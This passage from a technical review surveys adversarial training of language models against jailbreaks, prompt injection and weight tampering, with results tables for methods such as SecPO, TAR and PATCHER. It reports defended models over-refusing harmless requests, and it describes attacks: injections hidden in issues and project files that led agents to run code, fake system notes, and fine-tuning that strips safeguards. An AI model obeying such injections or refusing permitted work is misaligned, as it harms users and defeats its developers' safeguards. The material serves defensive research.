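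*Adversarial Self-Distillation*, published in October 2026, retested the released DAT models and found any-attack rates of 47 percent for Llama-3-8B and 44 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the increase came from a different implementation of PAIR, which succeeded 38 percent of the time on Llama and 35 percent on Qwen. The DAT models had also learned one stock refusal, which made up more than 99 percent of their answers to plain harmful requests. When the researchers wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer for the Qwen model, it usually broke off or repeated itself instead of refusing directly, and it sometimes complied.

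The paper's own method attacks the model with real text instead of edited embeddings, lets it answer, and trains it to continue each answer as it would have if it had seen the original request. This lowered the any-attack rate to 8 percent for Llama and 14 percent for Qwen, so training against realistic attacks can work better than training against edited embeddings. However, the method changed the training loss as well as the adversary, and it trained on every type of attack in the test. It also needed about 228,000 attempts per round to find attacks for Llama, a search that embedding attacks avoid. The Qwen model trained this way answered only 31.2 percent of XSTest requests, compared with 50.0 percent for DAT.

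### Giving more weight to hard examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the adversary as it is and change how its results count. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss over a batch with

τ log [average of exp(loss / τ)]

A smaller τ gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last one gets 25 percent of the weight in an ordinary average, 33 percent at τ = 10 and 95 percent at τ = 1. WARDEN can learn τ gradually or recalculate it for each batch, within a limit on how far the weights can be from equal.

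The table shows results for the version that recalculates τ, except in the last row, where the program learned it. Attack success is the average over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model | Base method | Attack success, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5% → 47.5% | 58.2 → 56.5 |
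| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5% → 95% | 51.5 → 52.4 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 → 5.8 | 100% → 95% | 53.6 → 54.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6 → 6.5 | 97.5% → 97.5% | 45.0 → 44.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100% → 100% | 64.2 → 64.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3.1 → 1.3 | 90% → 100% | 63.5 → 63.5 |

WARDEN helped most where the base method had left many weaknesses, though on Zephyr-7B it did so partly by refusing half of the harmless requests. Learning τ for Llama-3-8B with CAT stopped all four attacks but reduced the share of harmless requests answered to 65 percent. Putting more emphasis on the worst cases sometimes reduced robustness. On Mistral-7B, robustness was highest at a moderate limit on the weights and declined beyond it. With τ fixed at one setting, attacks succeeded 53.6 percent of the time, more often than with no reweighting.

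### What the gains depend on

The attack budget has to be large enough to cover useful attacks and small enough that the model can resist them. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit in a test, the embedding attack broke every model they had trained. Even with a limit, larger budgets made the models less useful. A developer can also adjust the strength of the defense after training. *MixAT* scaled the weight changes from training by various factors and found that factors between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 made the models refuse far too much.

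Including ordinary data in training keeps the model from adopting the simplest solution, refusing everything. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* reports that after a single round of training, Llama-3-8B's XSTest compliance was 75.6 percent with ordinary data and zero without it. With conventional refusal training instead of the paper's own method, the figures were 40.4 and 1.2 percent. These experiments used text attacks, but CAT creates the same incentive to refuse. CAPO shows that keeping the model close to the original can sometimes prevent blanket refusal without ordinary data.

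However, training on ordinary conversations doesn't teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B refused 76 percent of XSTest's requests for definitions and 56 percent of its questions about historical events, while the original refused none. Adding such harmless requests to the training data may not be enough to fix the problem. They made up half of the ordinary data for the self-distilled Llama model, which still answered only 44 percent of XSTest's requests.

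The protection also depends on how closely a jailbreak resembles a small change in the embeddings. A GCG suffix adds tokens, which an embedding attack cannot do, but it exploits the same sensitivity to small, precisely chosen changes. CAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 47.5 to 7.5 percent. PAIR writes a new request in ordinary language, and its success rate on the same model went from 67.5 to 70 percent after CAT training. WARDEN was not tested against PAIR or the generated prompts that defeated CAT, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting known attacks does not guarantee protection against very different ones. Training on embedding attacks has also worked poorly against prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

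## Attacks on token embeddings, used against prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads. The user is harmless, unlike in a jailbreak. *SecPO* mentions a real incident in which an attacker opened an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions in its title. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

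Agents can't solve this problem by refusing. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PIPETTE*, an agent that stops work blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an inbox that contains one malicious email, the agent has to ignore the instruction in that email and still summarize the rest.

*SecPO* trained models against both an embedding adversary and a text adversary. It dropped the embedding version after a few trials and got good results with text, but its tests do not show clearly how much worse the embedding version was.

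### The embedding trials

The trials built on an earlier defense, Meta-SecAlign. It puts the user's instructions and the untrusted data in separate types of message, then trains the model on data containing injections written from a fixed template. Each example pairs a good response, which does what the user asked, with a bad one, which follows the injection. The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one while keeping the model close to an undefended copy, the reference model.

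The embedding adversary added ten vectors to the text of each injection. It started with the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and", then adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the bad response more likely. It scattered the vectors through the injection, put them together between two sentences, or put them at the end. The two step counts and three placements gave six versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

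All figures in the table are percentages. The average covers six ability tests, including the three shown. An attack counts as successful if at least one of six prewritten injections works.

| Training attack | Steps | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Following instructions (AlpacaEval2) | Average of six tests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.5 | 82.9 | 23.7 | 46.9 | 98.1 |
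| Fixed text only | – | 46.7 | 84.4 | 24.0 | 47.3 | 1.8 |
| Vectors scattered | 5 | 45.3 | 82.6 | 18.3 | 48.2 | 7.0 |
| Vectors scattered | 10 | 40.4 | 79.8 | 17.2 | 43.9 | 4.4 |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 45.2 | 83.0 | 18.4 | 48.1 | 3.3 |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 25.9 | 69.7 | 16.9 | 38.4 | 2.2 |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 46.7 | 83.5 | 19.6 | 46.4 | 4.4 |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 38.9 | 80.4 | 17.0 | 43.0 | 2.2 |

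No embedding version resisted these attacks as well as the model trained on fixed text. Ten steps gave more protection than five for every placement, but lowered average ability by 3 to 10 points. The five-step versions kept roughly the same average ability, though for two of them this was because of unusually high scores on one small science test. All six versions became worse at following instructions.

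### An adversary that writes text

The text adversary was a language model that wrote candidate injections for each of 19,157 training examples. For each example, it ran eight parallel searches of 30 rounds. In each round, a second model rated how far the model in training had obeyed each injection and suggested improvements. Training then used the best of the example's 240 candidates. The searches produced about 4.6 million candidates in total, and training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

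This adversary could write only text, but it knew the user's request and the surrounding data, which a real attacker often has to guess. In one training example, the user asked for a program to find the prime numbers in a range. The injection repeated that request word for word, then added a fake system note that required an anagram of "fire" as a final validation step. Someone who plants text on a public web page usually doesn't know what request to copy but could guess it, so this knowledge is an extra resource rather than an extra power. The test attackers had the same knowledge, so less informed attackers would probably succeed less often than they did.

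The researchers saved the injections they had made against Llama and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. They tested it on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and calendars. An attacker with up to 800 attempts per case succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases against the newly trained model, compared with 78.8 percent against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3 percent against the undefended model. With so few cases, the true rate for the new defense could plausibly be from 3.6 to 17.2 percent.

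The defended model was not noticeably less capable. It averaged 89.1 percent on the six ability tests, compared with 88.9 percent for the undefended model, and completed 90.7 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7 percent.

Most of the injections that still worked presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment. The agent also wrote and ran a program with weak cryptography, because a project file contained a claim that the tests would not pass otherwise.

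### Separating the adversary from the loss

The defended models also used a new loss function. Under DPO, the reference model reads the injected data, and because it is undefended, it tends to obey the injection. Keeping the new model close to this reference therefore works against security. The SecPO loss gives the reference model the clean data instead. For a good response g and a bad response b, training minimizes −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and

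m = β log [P(g | injected) / P₀(g | clean)] − β log [P(b | injected) / P₀(b | clean)]

P is the model being trained, P₀ is the reference model, and β is 0.1. DPO uses the same formula with "injected" in all four places. In both cases, an example's weight in the training update is proportional to σ(−m).

Suppose an injection shifts the undefended model's log probabilities by 30 in favor of the bad response. At the start of training, m is 0 under DPO and −3 under SecPO, so the example's weight is 0.50 under DPO and 0.95 under SecPO. Once training has exactly undone the shift, the weights have fallen to 0.05 and 0.50. By then, DPO has almost stopped learning from the example, while SecPO is still making the bad response less likely.

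The next table shows the two changes separately, with all figures in percentages. The three adaptive attacks were not used in training. Genetic and TAP revise an injection up to 800 times, while PISmith trains an attacking model and gives it ten tries.

| Model | Training injections | Loss | Fixed attacks | Genetic | TAP | PISmith | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed | DPO | 1.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 | 47.3 |
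| Llama-3.1-8B | Searched | DPO | 2.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Searched | SecPO | 1.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed | DPO | 2.9 | 93.7 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Searched (saved) | DPO | 5.5 | 60.9 | 46.5 | 6.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Searched (saved) | SecPO | 1.8 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 89.1 |

On Llama, the stronger adversary accounts for most of the improvement. On Qwen, which trained on injections made against a different model, the new loss contributed more against the genetic attack. The table doesn't include a model trained with the new loss and fixed injections, so it doesn't show what the loss would achieve alone. The researchers did not run the 800-attempt AgentDojo test on the Qwen model trained with searched injections and DPO, so it is unknown how much each change contributed to the 8.8 percent result.

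In another experiment, they isolated the adversary's effect by taking SecOPD, a different method of training against prompt injection, and replacing only its training injections with the saved ones. The genetic attack's success rate fell from 86.7 to 34.4 percent.

The fixed-attack test is a poor guide to robustness against adaptive attackers. With DPO, switching to searched injections made both models slightly worse against fixed attacks and much better against adaptive ones. The embedding trials used only the fixed test. Two versions scored 2.2 percent on it, about the same as the 2.3 percent for the Llama model trained on searched injections with the same loss. They might resist adaptive attacks as well as that model does, or as poorly as the model trained on fixed injections. The evidence of lost capability is firmer, since those two versions averaged 38.4 and 43.0 percent on the ability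 tests, compared with 47.1 percent for the model trained on searched injections.

### Why embedding attacks did better against jailbreaks

One possible reason is that the vectors had no perturbation budget. Xhonneux and colleagues moved the existing vectors of a prompt by small amounts, while *SecPO* inserted new ones. Robustness to unbounded vectors may demand too much of a model, and the theorem by Fu and Wang covers only bounded shifts. But in practice the inserted vectors could move only a little, because at the learning rate used, the optimizer typically moves each coordinate by about 0.0005 per step, or 0.005 in ten steps. Hu and colleagues also limited only the number of steps, and training on their embedding attacks still helped against jailbreaks.

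Unlike continuous adversarial training, the trials had no separate loss term for ordinary usefulness. The missing term cannot be the whole explanation, because training against the text adversary preserved average ability with the same DPO loss and no such term. CAPO also worked without one.

CAPO's reference model, unlike the one in the trials, sees the request without the attack, and this difference may matter more. Xhonneux and colleagues chose this design because they found that attacking the reference model's input made DPO training unstable. The SecPO loss treats the reference model similarly, but the researchers never combined it with embedding attacks. That experiment would show whether the loss or the adversary was at fault.

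The low baseline explains less, because it cannot account for the rise in attack success or the models' loss of ability. Fixed text had already reduced attack success to 1.8 percent, which left little room for improvement on this test and could have hidden a benefit. Most of the undefended chatbots in the jailbreak study, by contrast, were easy to break.

The task itself may also be harder. A chatbot can give every harmful request the same refusal, but the right answer to an injected document depends on the text around the injection. The adaptive attacks on agents also reword instructions in ordinary language. Embedding training did little against some jailbreaks of that kind, so it might also do poorly in an adaptive test here. Six versions of one model with one loss are too few to choose between these explanations.

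### Other adversaries for agents

Other attempts in 2026 to train agents against prompt injection have mostly used text. The largest is OpenAI's. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking model alongside a varied group of defenders, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks reject changes that break these rules. It also has extra resources, including repeated queries to the defender and often the defender's token probabilities.

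OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Afterward, GPT-Red's attacks on the model in scenarios from a public competition succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. On these and other held-out attacks and tasks, the model's average resistance rate ranged from just over 50 to 89 percent. Training against an adversary can therefore be useful even if its attacks are weaker than those the model later faces.

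A training adversary that succeeds more often does not always produce a safer agent. He et al. compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found a working injection for 69 percent of the training tasks, and RL-Hammer for 33 percent. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections, the most effective of three held-out attacks succeeded 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's injections also gave worse protection in two of the other three comparisons, although each test had only 40 cases.

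He and colleagues attribute this to repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it rewords the trick instead of looking for another. They gave their own attacker an extra reward for successful injections that did not rely on its earlier tricks. Training on the results lowered the 27.5 percent figure to 20.0 percent.

Their experiments also show how much capability an agent can lose in training. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate recorded good behavior on RL-Hammer's injections, its success on ordinary tasks fell from 40.2 to 15.5 percent. With their full method, it was 41.2 percent. That method rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. It also favors individual tokens that would be more likely if someone had told the agent to ignore the injection.

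The adversary may also need to keep changing. In *CoDeL* (2026), training on a fixed set of attacks cut the attacks' success rate from 40.4 to 4.5 percent within three rounds, leaving little more to learn from them. An attacker that learned alongside the agent kept finding new weaknesses for longer. *CoER* (2026) trains each side against earlier versions of its opponent as well as the current one.

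Other researchers have varied where the injection appears and what it asks for. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18 percent of the time as a follow-up message and 53 percent in retrieved material. Training a small model on injections in several such places cut their success rate in retrieved material from 65.5 to 6.1 percent, and the model still solved 78 to 82 percent of arithmetic problems without an attack. *LocalAlign* (2026) trains on bad responses close to the right one, such as recommending the wrong product from a list, because models trained on obvious injections may not learn to resist subtle ones.

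## Attacks on model weights

An adversary that can edit a model's weights can change anything about its behavior. Anyone can edit the weights once they are published. If the weights are private, only a thief or an insider can edit them freely, though customers of a fine-tuning service can change them indirectly by supplying training data. An adversary that edits weights is therefore realistic to train against for a published model, but stronger than realistic for the same model if people can reach it only through a website.

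### How publication changes the threat

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show this. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, in the same way, because people already had copies. A developer who might publish a model's weights later should therefore treat attacks on the weights as realistic before release.

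A fine-tuning service gives customers less power than access to the weights would, but they may not need much. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI has never published. The provider can screen the training data, but customers can get around this by hiding the harmful behavior behind a trigger or mixing a few harmful examples into a harmless dataset (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026, *TAMPERBENCH*).

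### Small changes that smooth the loss

Some developers alter the weights during training without having any attacker in mind. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, looks for weights that still work well after a small worst-case change:

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(θ + δ) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

The adversary usually takes a single step. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the most damaging change of small size ρ is approximately ρg/‖g‖, which raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖. For example, if g is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.01, the change is (0.006, 0.008) and the loss rises by about 0.05. The program then computes the gradient at the altered weights and uses it to update the original weights.

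SAM favors flat regions of the loss over sharp ones. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its training loss has two valleys. The first follows 50(θ − 1)² and reaches zero, while the second follows 0.1 + 0.5(θ − 4)², which is wider but never falls below 0.1. Ordinary training favors the first valley because its minimum is lower. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.5 at the bottom of the first valley and 0.105 at the bottom of the second, so SAM favors the second. This can improve performance on new data, where the loss differs slightly from the training loss. For example, if new data shifted both valleys sideways by 0.1, the losses at the two original minima would also be 0.5 and 0.105.

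Adversarial weight perturbation applies the same idea to robustness. It alters the weights as well as the inputs during adversarial training, so that the network's resistance to attacks on its training images carries over better to new images. Both methods use the adversary to find better weights, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could carry out the attack.

Researchers have recently used SAM in unlearning, where the attack is realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues found that retraining a model on a few examples of the forgotten material, known as relearning, can restore much of the knowledge. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) made Zephyr-7B forget hazardous biology using NPO, a standard unlearning method, both alone and with several ways of smoothing the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent. On the biology exam, lower is better,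 guessing scores 25 and the original model about 63.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Biology, no attack | Biology, 20 examples relearned | Biology, 60 examples relearned | Biology, 20 examples relearned three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| With SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| With random weight changes | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| With averaged weights | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

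Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) gave the most protection but lowered general knowledge by 2 points. Averaging the weights from different stages of training, which involves no adversary, worked almost as well against the mildest attack without lowering general knowledge. SAM's worst-case search mattered most when the attacker repeated the same 20 examples.

The SAM adversary changes the weights much less than a real attacker can. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 for the whole network, which is about 0.0000001 per weight when spread evenly over 7 billion weights. One step of fine-tuning at a typical learning rate of 0.00001 can move each weight about 80 times as far. The attacks used in training therefore do not include the realistic ones, and the protection probably comes from the smoother loss. Raising ρ to 0.1 did not help because the changes interfered with the unlearning itself, and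 at 0.001 they had little effect.

Training against weight changes also helped against attacks on the input. Optimized jailbreak text recovered much of the forgotten knowledge from the model trained with NPO alone, but none from the models trained with SAM or random weight changes. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies SAM to models that process both images and text, to keep relearning from restoring hallucinations that training had removed. The paper also cites theoretical work on a duality between SAM and adversarial training on inputs, which may explain why protection against weight changes carries over to input attacks.

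### Simulating an attacker who fine-tunes the model

Tamper-resistant training runs the attacker's fine-tuning inside the training loop. The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune for perhaps 500 steps, but who does not have a large share of the compute needed to train a model from scratch.

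To remove hazardous knowledge, TAR first adds an ordinary safeguard. It trains the model to turn hazardous text into random-looking activations while still predicting other text well. It then repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. **Attack.** Starting from the current weights, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, for example on hazardous biology papers.
2. **Measure.** At regular points along the way, such as every fourth step, the program measures how well the safeguard is holding and computes the gradient that would strengthen it.
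3. **Preserve.** Back at the weights from before the attack, the program computes a second gradient, which keeps the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were.
4. **Update.** The program adds the two gradients, with adjustable weights, and uses the sum to update the weights from before the attack. It discards the attacked weights.

The first two steps form the inner loop, and the last two complete the outer loop. Together they minimize

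λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where L_TR measures how badly the safeguard has failed after an attack, and L_retain measures damage to ordinary ability.

Step 4 is approximate because it applies a gradient computed at the attacked weights to the original weights. Suppose an attack lowers a weight from 5 to 2, and the gradient at 2 shows that a higher value would be safer. TAR then raises the original weight from 5 to, say, 5.1. This helps if the next attack again subtracts 3, ending at 2.1, but not if fine-tuning always ends at 2 wherever it starts. An exact gradient would account for how the starting weight affects the final one, but calculating it through 64 steps of fine-tuning takes too much compute for a large model.

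The choice of L_TR was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, it learned to make the loss very high for the attacker's first few steps, after which the loss fell quickly. They got much better results by maximizing entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. The simulated attacker then made little progress at any point in its 64 steps. In one test on new biology data, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, meaning the model typically gave the correct next token a probability below 1 in 1,000.

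### What TAR resisted and what it cost

The table shows the original results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. "After attack" is an average over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. LLMU resisted these attacks best among the earlier methods in the comparison.

| Hazardous subject | Training | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge, before attack | Hazardous knowledge, after attack |
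|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology | LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry | LLMU | 67.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity | LLMU | 66.1 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

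Models trained with TAR still scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning, while fine-tuning undid most of LLMU's effect. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 7.5 to 12.6 points.

Much of that loss came from weighting the tamper-resistance term heavily. With the initial safeguard alone, general knowledge was 59.7 percent and hazardous biology knowledge after attack was 61.6 percent. Adding tamper-resistance training with λ_TR = 1 raised general knowledge to 62.5 percent and lowered hazardous knowledge to 39.9 percent. Raising λ_TR to 4 lowered hazardous knowledge by another 4.7 points but also lowered general knowledge by 7.8 points, so a developer could reasonably prefer the weaker setting.

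TAR's simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps, but its protection held against real attacks of 500 steps. Longer simulated attacks gave longer-lasting protection. Beyond 500 steps, resistance depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues originally reported more consistent resistance at 1,000 steps, but later discovered that a software error had made the test attacks reuse data orders from training.

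The protection was less reliable against different kinds of attack. When an attacker fine-tuned the model on ordinary text before switching to hazardous biology, accuracy recovered to 58.7 percent. After the researchers added a 64-step version of this attack to training, accuracy recovered to only 29.7 percent. The finished model was still weaker against attacks that used some unfamiliar learning rates or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights.

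TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on a model trained with TAR, compared with 72.5 percent on the original. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The version of TAR for hazardous knowledge still allowed harmless fine-tuning, and training on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions by 5 points. But if a customer's data accidentally included hazardous material, the customer could end up with a much worse model, because TAR makes training on such material reduce general ability along with hazardous knowledge.

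### Independent tests

Che and colleagues compared TAR with seven other unlearning methods, all applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to weights or activations. The table shows some of their results. The first four columns of figures are percentages, and the conversation score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Hazardous biology, no attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation | Unlearning score |
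|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but the resulting model often had trouble writing fluent text. The unlearning score accounts for this by subtracting the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge, then dividing by the largest possible loss of hazardous knowledge. For TAR, accuracy on hazardous knowledge fell by 0.42 and general ability (a weighted average in which conversation counts for half) fell by 0.38, so the score is (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, or 0.09.

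The other methods preserved more of the models' ability, but fine-tuning reversed their effects almost immediately. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 harmless biology papers raised accuracy on hazardous material by more than 25 points. That little harmless text could hardly have taught the models the hazardous material, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

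Che and colleagues trained their own TAR models with only 16 simulated attack steps and 200 updates, so their results may not show the method at its best. But Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem in a model released by TAR's developers. Their benchmark covers 21 open-weight models and nine tampering attacks. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 versions of the attack and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's knowledge score by more than a tenth. The limit matters because an attack can also damage the attacker's copy of the model. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful answered only 18 percent of knowledge questions correctly, down from 59 percent.

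All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the highest score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but before any attack it also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, from about 45 to 18 percent. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Harmful answers from such a model are probably less useful to an attacker than the score of 0.76 suggests, but only because the model is less capable overall.

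Hossain and colleagues also retrained three models with each of seven defenses, using the settings the defenses' developers recommended. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to 7 to 9 percent but still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

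The defenses worked better against weak attackers. When the researchers limited attacks to 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data, and tuned the defenses for that attack, a defense called Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such protection could help against customers of a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the data and the number of steps, but someone with the weights can train for longer. It could also reduce accidental damage, since even harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to give harmful answers.

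Casper and colleagues similarly conclude in their open-weight review that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defense can only make the attack harder. Developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers have found that the best methods last for only several hundred. Even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of tampering, because each existing method uses a narrow one.

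Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, which does not require training against an adversary. One project filtered its data this way using less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and its models resisted relearning the material for thousands of training steps. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents, and the models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answer. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests.

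### Longer simulated attacks

A newer method suggests that TAR's simulated attacks may have been too short. PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), runs 300 steps of malicious fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights as a vector, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without that change, using the loss

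α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

where L is the ordinary loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. The cycle runs 15 times. Reusing each attack saves a great deal of computation. PATCHER needs 4,500 attack steps in total, while running a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

The researchers tested it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. The table gives the percentage of new harmful requests that the model then answered.

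| Source of the harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (also used to train PATCHER) | 56.0 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 97.0 | 71.4 |

PATCHER's advantage was largest when the attacker's data came from the same source as the simulated attacks' data, and it almost disappeared when the attacker used Toxic-DPO. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in these tests, perhaps partly because of how this group set it up on a much smaller model.

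After the attack, PATCHER's model was about as good at math as the model with ordinary safety training, so the defense did not stop it from learning a harmless task. PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for TAR. Putting all the weight on the attacked model (α = 1) made the model most resistant but sometimes incoherent, which resembles TAR's problem with fluency.

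Protection improved quickly as the simulated attacks grew from 50 to 300 steps, and more slowly after that. The paper offers a theory for this. It compares the gradient used in training with the one that would best protect against the real attack, and shows that for a small learning rate η the relative error is at most about

η [ M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train) ]

T_test and T_train are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks. M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses change, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. The formula correctly predicts that longer simulated attacks help, but it cannot explain how much they help. If the real attack has 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps narrows the gap only from 1,950 to 1,700, so the formula's limit falls by 13 percent at most. The proof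 also assumes that both attacks use the same data, and the results for Toxic-DPO suggest that this condition is important.

PATCHER also made text jailbreaks less successful, although it never trained on them. Optimized suffixes (GCG) worked on 15.0 percent of requests, compared with 53.5 percent after ordinary safety training and 47.0 percent after latent adversarial training. For requests reworded by another model (PAIR), the figures were 53.5, 95.5 and 55.0 percent. This is some evidence that training against weight attacks can be worthwhile even for a model whose weights stay private. However, it comes from one small model that began with no safety training, and two other defenses against weight changes, TAR and Vaccine, made the same model easier to jailbreak with PAIR.

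### Using tampering only as a test

A developer can also attack the weights without training against the attack. The developer copies the finished model, fine-tunes the copy, tests what it can do and then deletes it. The released model stays the same, so the test does not reduce its capabilities. Che and colleagues recommend such tests for open-weight models, where they measure a real threat, and also for models that people can only prompt, where they can indicate a risk from input attacks that nobody has discovered.

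The second use is to estimate the most that any prompt could draw out of a model. A search through prompts gives only a lower limit. Tampering can give a rough upper limit, if fine-tuning brings out at least as much as any prompt could. In the comparison of unlearning methods, the best prompt found got 34 percent accuracy from the RMU model and the best tampering attack got 57 percent, so under that assumption the best possible prompt would score somewhere between the two.

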